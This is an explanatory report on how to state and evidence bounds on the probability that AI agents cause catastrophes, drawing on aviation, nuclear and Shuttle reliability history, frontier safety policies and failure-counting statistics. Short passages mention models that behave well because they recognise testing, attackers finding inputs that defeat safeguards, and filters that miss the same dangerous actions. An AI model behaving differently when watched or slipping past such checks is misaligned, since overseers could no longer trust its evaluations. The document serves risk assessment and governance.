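# Bounding the Probability of Catastrophic Failure in Capable AI Systems, and What the Bound Costs in Capability

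## What it means to bound the probability of a catastrophe

Bounding the probability of a catastrophe means claiming that the chance of a very harmful event stays below a stated level over a stated amount of use. Engineers have made such claims about reactors and spacecraft for half a century, and some researchers now want AI developers to make them too.

Suppose a company must say how likely its AI agent is to cause a disaster. The agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself by writing code, calling other software and using the internet, and it handles a million tasks a day, or 365 million a year. If each task independently carries a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^365,000,000, or about 31%. For the yearly chance to be one in ten thousand, the risk per task would have to be about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³, or roughly one in 3.7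 trillion.

### What the claim has to contain

A catastrophic failure is an event of stated, very large harm to which the system's own behaviour or its misuse contributes. The size of the harm is a choice; in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) have in mind tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a significant disruption of the social and political order. The bound is the level that the probability of such an event is claimed not to exceed. The exposure is the amount of use that the probability covers, such as one request, one task or one year of deployment. An illustrative target from Buhl and colleagues specifies the harm, the bound and the exposure: a chance below one in ten million, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

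A claim can be meaningless if it leaves the exposure vague. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task that an agent can complete only by passing a series of milestones in order. In one example with four milestones, the evaluators start the agent ten times at each, and it fails all forty times. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone would produce that record 2.5% of the time, so the evaluators cannot rule out such an agent at 97.5% confidence. The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row (a chance of about 6 in 100,000 from any given start), and the evaluators can bound the probability of completion at 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the same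 bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

The remaining part of the claim is confidence, which is how strongly the evidence supports the bound. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical acceptance rule for a customer-support service. The operator accepts a given version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one conversation about a billing dispute is below 2.5%. The 2.5% is a limit on the service's failure probability, while the 95% describes the assessment method, which would set the bound below the true probability in at most 5% of repetitions.

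### Where the question came from

Claims that bound the probability of a catastrophe grew out of reliability engineering. By 1971 NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of equipment malfunctions, so that an analyst can calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of the malfunctions. Officials who wanted to reassure the public about nuclear power took up the method, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) by Tom Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The summary of their study, published in 1975, gave very low accident probabilities and hid how uncertain they were, and the NRC disavowed it after a scathing outside review. Two months later, in 1979, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the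 study had identified as significant risks, and the method slowly came back into use. In August 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* whether anyone can design powerful AI systems that are "provably unlikely to take a harmful action", and proposed calculating a bound on the probability of harm while the system runs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, took the industry standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors as its model and judged strong assurance of frontier systems impossible with current methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes methods for such assurance as neither common nor practical for these systems.

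### Why a clean record is not a bound

An estimate of a probability and an upper bound on it can differ widely, as the Space Shuttle's flight record shows. An estimate is a best guess, while an upper bound is a value high enough that the evidence would be unlikely if the true probability were higher. Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry into the 1986 loss of Challenger, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, there had been 24 flights and no losses, so the crudest estimate, losses divided by flights, was zero. The 95% upper bound is the largest chance of loss per flight, p, for which 24 safe flights would still have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 gives a p of about 12%. The flight record alone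 was therefore consistent with the managers' figure and with one ten thousand times higher.

The true risk may well have been near that ceiling. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, cite a retrospective NASA analysis that puts the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12, and Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights. A vehicle with that risk on each flight would complete 24 flights safely about one time in eight. The 1 in 12 estimate was informed by two accidents, but it is consistent with the clean record that preceded them.

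If the agent that performs a million tasks a day goes a year without a disaster, the same arithmetic gives a 95% upper bound of about 8 in a billion per task. That bound still allows an average of three disasters a year.

A bound based on a system's record holds only if the record comes from conditions like those the bound is meant to cover. Engineers call the probability distribution of inputs and conditions in real use the operational profile. Zhao points out that if a test misrepresents this profile, more observations will not correct the error. Bengio raises two worries specific to AI. Attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and a model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave well for that reason.

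A record can also look clean because people count near-failures as successes. Hot gas had eroded the seals of the Shuttle's booster rockets on flights before the Challenger accident. The seals were not supposed to erode, yet officials took each safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

### Randomness and ignorance

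A disaster can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, which *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) says remains even under perfect knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which better evidence can reduce. The error bar around a measured failure rate reflects epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that it shrinks as data accumulate, while the randomness of each single event does not. The division depends on the analyst's model. In an example from *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), a coin toss counts as random until somebody measures the coin's full physical state, which reveals that the uncertainty was epistemic. For a fixed, deterministic program, Zhao treats uncertainty about which inputs will arrive as aleatory and uncertainty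 about which inputs trigger a failure as epistemic.

When the estimated probability of a catastrophe is very small, most of the risk tends to come from the chance that the estimate is wrong. Say the developer is 99% sure that the agent's risk is one in a trillion per task, and allows a 1% chance that some overlooked flaw makes it one in a billion. The risk for the year is then 0.99 × 0.04% + 0.01 × 31%, or about 0.34%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the possible flaw. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total, while making the agent ten times safer in the case without a flaw would reduce it by only about a tenth.

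A 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, four times the predicted rate. Three events is a small sample, and the study covered only American plants, but if its rate had held worldwide, the chance of three or more melts would have been about 4%. The causes matter more than the count. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had left out of the relevant calculation. At Chernobyl, operators made kinds of errors that existing risk analyses did not cover. Only Fukushima resulted from a risk that analysts already knew about.

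### Reliability and safety

An agent can do exactly what its user asks every time and still contribute to a catastrophe. Reliability means performing a required service without failure, while safety means freedom from intolerable harm. In a column for Communications of the ACM, software safety researcher Nancy Leveson gives the example of a gun that may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert. In a crowded mall, the same gun is just as reliable but no longer safe. Similarly, an agent that flawlessly helps a criminal shut down a hospital has met its user's requirements, and one that wrongly refuses half of all ordinary requests is unreliable but not necessarily dangerous.

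Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, including the software, the people and their surroundings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because parts that each work as intended may interact badly. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) accuses AI researchers of mistaking a model's reliability for safety. A low error rate on test questions is evidence about the model, but bounding the probability of catastrophic failure also requires an argument about who uses the model, with what tools and under whose supervision. Developers in other industries set out such an argument in a document called a safety case.

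Leveson goes further and urges engineers, in her Communications of the ACM column, to stop pretending that probabilistic estimates of safety have anything to do with reality. In virtually every accident she has studied, a risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. But accident reports are a skewed sample because they leave out systems that never failed. Benjamin and colleagues looked at whole programmes and found more manageable errors. The actual risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. For the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in great haste, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Delta, which inherited proven technology, the two were nearly equal. These findings support adding a margin to a calculated bound, and a larger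 margin where the technology is new. AI has no comparable history from which to estimate how large its margin should be.

### Why capable AI is harder than an aircraft part

In the usual method of designing aircraft engines, as Feynman described it, engineers first learn the properties and limits of the materials, then test bearings and other components separately, and assemble the engine last. By then they understand most of the ways it can fail. AI developers can't build up their understanding this way. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody specifies the resulting behaviour or can fully determine it from those numbers afterwards. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) starts from the premise that developers may be unable to anticipate or observe every way an agent can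 fail before release.

The inputs are also open-ended. Designers can largely state the range of loads and temperatures an engine part will meet, but a general-purpose agent accepts anything a user can type or a web page can contain. A tester also cannot assume that similar inputs carry similar risk. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a question's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of one older language model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

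A bound on the probability of failure for ordinary users does not cover attackers, however much testing supports it. An attacker searches for an input that defeats a safeguard and can then send it repeatedly. As a result, a failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary tasks may occur in nearly every task the attacker submits.

The system also changes. Zhao counts the model, its standing instructions, its filters and the documents it can retrieve as parts of the configuration being assessed, and changing any of them can make earlier evidence less relevant. Capability can grow even when the model stays the same, because users find better prompts and build better software around it. Buhl and colleagues therefore sketch a safety case that allows for one year of such expected gains and a limited amount of further training, after which the developer has to write a new one.

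### What a tighter bound might cost

Any developer can meet any bound with an agent that refuses every task. The interesting cases involve agents that still perform some tasks. Capability cost is what the developer gives up to meet the bound, whether through worse performance on tasks, refusals of legitimate requests, extra computing power, a narrower range of use, or more time. Bengio lists this tradeoff among his open questions, asking how a system can avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it.

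The Shuttle's history suggests that reducing the risk of failure sometimes means giving up performance, but not always. Its engineers supposed that turbine blades would take about twice as long to crack at 104% of rated power as at 109%, but heavier payloads called for the higher setting. Hamlin found more generally that risk can rise when a programme trades safety margin for performance. Yet when the engineers reshaped and insulated the blades, the cracking stopped, at least up to the time Feynman wrote, and he mentions no loss of power. A developer can also tighten a bound without changing the system, by testing it for longer. This delays release, and Li and colleagues treat the delay as a trade-off against the risk of releasing with failures still undiscovered.

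The developer with the million daily tasks therefore needs to know whether it can get evidence to support the bound it wants to state, and whether it would have to make its system less capable if the public or a regulator asked for a stricter one.

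## Choosing the event, the number and the exposure

The developer with a million daily tasks has to write down its claim before it can look for evidence. A first attempt might be: "Over the next year, the probability that our agent causes an incident with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence." This claim includes a harm, a bound, an exposure and a level of confidence, but two honest people could still disagree about whether a particular disaster had violated it.

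### Deciding what counts

Suppose a criminal group plans a mass poisoning with the agent's help, 2,000 people die, and the group could have found most of the instructions in a library. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start from the legal "but-for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. Since that test alone would include many harms to which the model contributed only marginally, they suggest that a limit could cover only the direct effects of developing, deploying or using the AI. An attack by a malicious user would count, but harm to workers displaced by AI would not.

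For harms that already occur without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The developer must also choose a baseline. If the baseline is a world in which competitors have released equally dangerous agents, the developer's own contribution looks small, and every competitor can choose the same baseline.

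The claim must also specify a time period. Twelve months might suit the business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and the harm it caused would then not count. The developer can avoid this by setting one period for use and a longer one for counting harm, though nobody could then say at the end of the year that the claim had held. The claim should also specify where harm counts. American regulators assess the risk a reactor poses to people within 50 miles, but an AI agent available worldwide can contribute to harm anywhere.

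If each task takes about a thousand actions, such as running a command or sending a message, the agent performs a billion actions a day. A better version of the claim would be: "We are 95% confident that the next twelve months of use, at up to a billion actions a day and with the present safeguards, has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of leading directly to an incident with at least 1,000 deaths that would not have happened without our agent. This includes incidents anywhere and at any later date." Investigators of the poisoning would then know to ask whether the group could have carried it out without the agent. The claim lapses if usage grows past the stated level or the developer removes a safeguard.

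### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known limit on the probability of catastrophic failure in any industry is probably one in a billion per flight hour. It appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a system failure that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft.

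British regulators derived the number for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all such failures. Because analysing every hazard against that total proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour. This was an early case of dividing a bound among the branches of an argument.

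Besides meeting the numerical limit, a manufacturer must show the FAA that no single failure leads to catastrophe. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed to them and to the single-failure rules have proved acceptably safe, but it does not treat one in a billion as a goal for the accident rate.

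Nuclear regulators express risk limits per year of operation. The NRC's benchmark for reactors is a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage need not harm the public, since the containment building may hold the radioactive material, but it comes before the worst accidents and is easier to estimate than deaths. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation limits the risk to people, treating a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require companies whose risk falls between them to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under that rule, a company may stop adding safety measures only when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

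### Why these limits do not carry over

If the developer used the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour, it would get a much weaker bound than it wants. If each action takes one second, a billion actions a day add up to about 100 million hours a year, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about one in ten. That is a thousand times the developer's own limit, and it covers only one failure condition. With a hundred conditions, each at the aviation limit, the developer should expect about ten catastrophes a year.

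The aviation figure also depends on a kind of evidence that AI developers mostly lack. The FAA intends the figure for "statistically controllable" hazards and considers it currently infeasible to assign probabilities to crew and maintenance errors. An AI agent misreading an instruction is more like a pilot making a mistake than a bearing wearing out. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the agency accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for specifying and checking the design, with more rigor required for more severe possible consequences.

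The British bands have a different limitation because they describe only the risk to one person. If everyone on Earth faced a one-in-a-million risk of death from AI each year, deaths would average about 8,000 a year. That individual risk could come from 8,000 accidents a year that each kill one person, or from a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that kills everyone. Regulators therefore often set separate limits on societal risk, the risk that a single event kills many people.

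Societal limits differ so much that a developer could find one to suit almost any product. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative target of one in ten million lies inside that range. Some regulators also lower the limit faster than the number of deaths rises. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

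Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. The maritime industry went further and worked out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death. It followed aviation's example and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out much of the benefit of a scientific advance.

### The dispute over probability limits

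Most AI developers set capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. They require extra safeguards once a model can do it. Koessler and colleagues want developers to also set risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm.

Their main argument is that capability is only a proxy for what the public cares about. A model with a dangerous skill may do little damage if few people want to misuse it or society has good defences, so a developer that ignores likelihood may set its capability thresholds too strictly. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. If the company sets the limit in advance, it can't decide after seeing an estimate that the estimate is acceptable. A regulator that limits the risk can leave companies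 free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on possible attackers. If reasonable experts put the yearly risk from a model anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, they will disagree about whether it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and a company that wants to release the model has an incentive to prefer the experts with lower estimates. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack so that no single assessor determines the total.

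Others object that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has countless consequences that its makers can neither foresee nor prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already decides who is responsible for which harms. They think limits on AI developers are especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible for it. Setting a limit also requires judging how much risk to life to accept for a given benefit. Companies already make that judgment implicitly whenever they release a model, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to make it.

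They propose a compromise in which a company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company then relies mainly on that level, called the capability threshold, to make decisions. For now, they want risk estimates to inform such decisions without determining them. The compromise still depends on the estimates that critics distrust, because somebody has to judge how likely a given ability is to lead to deaths, but it lets analysts make that judgment before a particular launch depends on it.

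Later work has disagreed more about what the numbers should cover than about whether to use them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, "directly caused by an AI model". She objected that the policy's figures lacked rigorous justification and that the word "directly" excluded harms that arise through long causal chains. The second objection conflicts with the suggestion to count only direct effects. Counting only direct effects makes it easier to decide whether an event qualifies, but it also allows a developer to keep its promise while its systems contribute to a disaster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts from government, industry, academia and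 civil society, favoured quantitative risk tiers, with systematic qualitative modelling where quantification fails.

### What regulators and developers state now

Developers of the most advanced models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but a word such as "moderate" is an acceptable estimate. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories normally define measurable tiers of model capability, and they may add estimates of risk. They must justify why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and include a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. If the risk is not acceptable, they must not proceed. A developer can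 follow all of these rules without stating a numerical limit on probability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, follows this pattern. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of such harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but expresses the result in capability tiers. A model in the second of the three weapons tiers gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because it keeps the measured risk from shrinking as competitors release stronger models. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment",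 and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

In its 2026 system cards and risk reports, Anthropic rates risks in words such as "very low" and "low". Without a number and an exposure, a reader can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, or whether the meaning has changed between reports.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published policies of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the 12 expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Most used vague capability thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", and none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass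 them. One of the few numerical thresholds came from OpenAI, which would act if AI helped it achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time comparable progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The assessors scored written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests.

The policies also differ on the harm. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate policy from its newer document, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above the 50 deaths in the newer document. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined neither term. A developer that leaves the harm undefined can decide after an accident that it was not the kind the developer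 had promised to prevent.

### From a yearly limit to a single action

Leaving out the exposure can change a claim's meaning even more than leaving the harm vague. Suppose the developer says the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If that means per year, the claim is far stricter than the developer's own target, but if it means per action, the agent, which takes a billion actions a day, would cause one catastrophe a day on average.

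To convert the yearly limit, the developer divides it by the number of actions. A billion actions a day is 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows each action an average risk of

10⁻⁴ ÷ (3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶,

or about 2.7 in ten million billion. This assumes that any action could be catastrophic.

Most actions probably give the agent no opportunity to contribute to a catastrophe. If only one in a million does, that leaves 365,000 such actions a year, and each can carry a risk of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 3.7 billion. But the developer has to show that it has sorted the actions correctly. The supposedly harmless ones are so numerous that an average risk of just 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per action would use up a tenth of the yearly limit. No test could measure a risk that small, so the developer needs a reason why these actions can't do serious damage, for instance that the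 agent performs them on a computer with no connection to anything important.

Failures may also be correlated, so that one makes others more likely. Dividing the limit by the number of actions is still safe, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the chances for each action, but it may be stricter than necessary. Suppose a new version of the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw, and a flawed version would cause a thousand catastrophes in a year while a sound one would cause none. The yearly chance of any catastrophe is still 1 in 10,000, which meets the developer's limit, although the average risk per action is 2.7 × 10⁻¹³, a thousand times the figure above. But the expected number of catastrophes is also a thousand times higher than if they came one at a time, so a limit on the chance of any catastrophe should come with a limit on the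 expected harm.

If safeguards tend to fail together, a developer who treats their failures as independent will underestimate the risk. Suppose two filters check the agent's actions and each misses one dangerous action in 100 million. If their misses are independent, both filters miss the same dangerous action only once in 10¹⁶. But if one dangerous action in ten billion takes a form that neither filter recognises, the true rate is at least a million times higher. The FAA warns manufacturers that failures they assume to be independent may not be, and asks them to look for shared causes such as a fire, a design error or faulty maintenance. Two filters trained on similar data may likewise miss the same actions.

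### Limits that fail to protect the public

A developer can guarantee that it meets its risk limit by setting the limit after it sees the test results. If a system completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 1 in 1,000 per task. A developer that then declares 1 in 1,000 acceptable will pass, but when the system handles a million tasks a day, that limit permits about a thousand failures daily. Outsiders would find this hard to detect today, because none of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed had documented how it arrives at the risk it will tolerate, and almost none sought outside guidance or public input.

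Even a well-chosen limit can be too weak if it applies to each company separately. Ten companies that each just meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year together expose the public to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 in 100 over a decade. The total could be higher if an attacker combined several models that are each safe on their own, a possibility Kasirzadeh points out. A government cap on each company's risk would have the same problem unless the regulator lowered the cap as more companies entered the market.

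American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits on the risk from explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. As Koessler and colleagues recount, they replaced these with one limit on the total risk, roughly equal to the sum of the old ones. A regulator of AI could likewise start from the total risk the public will accept, but it would then have to decide how much of that total each company may use.

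## Testing by counting failures

The most direct evidence for a bound comes from running the agent many times and counting its failures. To avoid causing a real catastrophe, testers run the agent in an isolated copy of its working environment and count the actions that would have been catastrophic in the real one.

### How many clean trials a bound requires

Suppose every test task carries the same independent chance of failure, p. As with the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, the 95% upper bound after n clean tasks is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for n gives

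n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean tasks. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so extra confidence costs far less testing than a tighter bound does.

If one task fails, the developer needs the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5%:

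(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 4.7 ÷ p.

| Bound per task | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure | Time for the clean run at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | about 4 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8 years |
| 1 in 3.7 trillion | 11 trillion | 17 trillion | 30,000 years |

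The last row shows the risk per task that corresponds to a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 for an agent that does a million tasks a day. If the developer tests the agent at the rate customers use it, it needs 30,000 years (3 × 10,000) of testing without a failure, whatever the daily number of tasks. Testing a hundred times faster would still take 300 years.

The developer also can't delete a failure from the record by repairing the agent, because the repaired agent is a different program and its count starts again at zero.

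### Why testing cannot reach the strictest bounds

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and flight computers were so expensive that they could rarely test more than ten. An AI developer can copy its agent far more cheaply. A million copies would cut the wait to about 14 months, if the developer could give them all realistic and independent work.

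Testing still takes too long if programmers repair faults as they appear. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers had repaired a program five times, reducing its failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. They extended the trend to one failure per billion hours, at one input a minute, and found that the programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs. Finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times the speed of normal use.

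Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so testers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In one command and control system, testers increased the total testing time nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which testers can rule out only with another long run without failures.

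Littlewood and Strigini then asked what a long clean run says about the future. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and described an observer's initial beliefs about it with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, a and b. After a clean period t₀, the probability of a further clean period t is

[(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

If an observer initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula reduces to t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so a year without a catastrophe would give only even odds that the next year will pass without one.

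That figure depends on the starting beliefs. An observer who gives more weight to low failure rates, with a = ½, would put the chance of a second clean year at 71%. The developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 requires a 99.99% chance. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can disagree about the details of how to represent ignorance, but argue that such differences can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

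They were hardly more hopeful about a developer's track record. If a company has built n products by the same method and all met the requirement, an observer who knows nothing else should estimate the chance that the next one will meet it as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

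Redundancy, such as having three separately written programs vote on every output, can lower a system's failure rate, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that the rate is low enough. Butler and Finelli worked through a case in which each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the chance of a system failure within an hour could be as high as 1 in 100. To show by testing that the programs are independent enough, engineers must show that any two of them fail together less often than the whole system is allowed to fail, which takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

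Faster computers have since moved the limits by letting engineers run far more simulated tests, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. But this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether each output is judged correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed ceiling, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

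### Adding what the developer already knows

A developer usually knows something about its system before testing starts. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor turns this knowledge into a complete prior, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When tests produce few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

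Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for beliefs that she can defend. She might be 90% sure, for example, that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that is least favourable to the claim. Suppose she holds a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, wants to claim a looser bound p, and sees n clean trials. The least favourable prior puts θ exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Her confidence in the bound is then at least

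θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical calculation in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation study, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that it is as safe as a human. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

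An assessor needs separate evidence for a 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Even then, no amount of driving without failures would support a bound tighter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in one.

An assessor who is 90% sure that the risk from the developer's agent is already far below the limit would need a clean record of about 7,500 years instead of 30,000. Believing that the agent can never cause a catastrophe would help much more. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case probability that a system with a given record will get through a further number of uses without failing. By their formula, an assessor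 who is 90% sure that the agent is incapable of catastrophe, and assumes nothing about the other 10%, can put the chance of a second clean year at 97% or more after one clean year. She would need almost 400 clean years to get the next year's risk down to 1 in 10,000. That 90% confidence would be hard to justify for an agent that writes code and uses the internet.

Aircraft regulators can build confidence in stages. A type of airliner may make hundreds of millions of flights, but it might make only a thousand test flights before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. An AI developer could expand access to its agent in the same way, though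 the public would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

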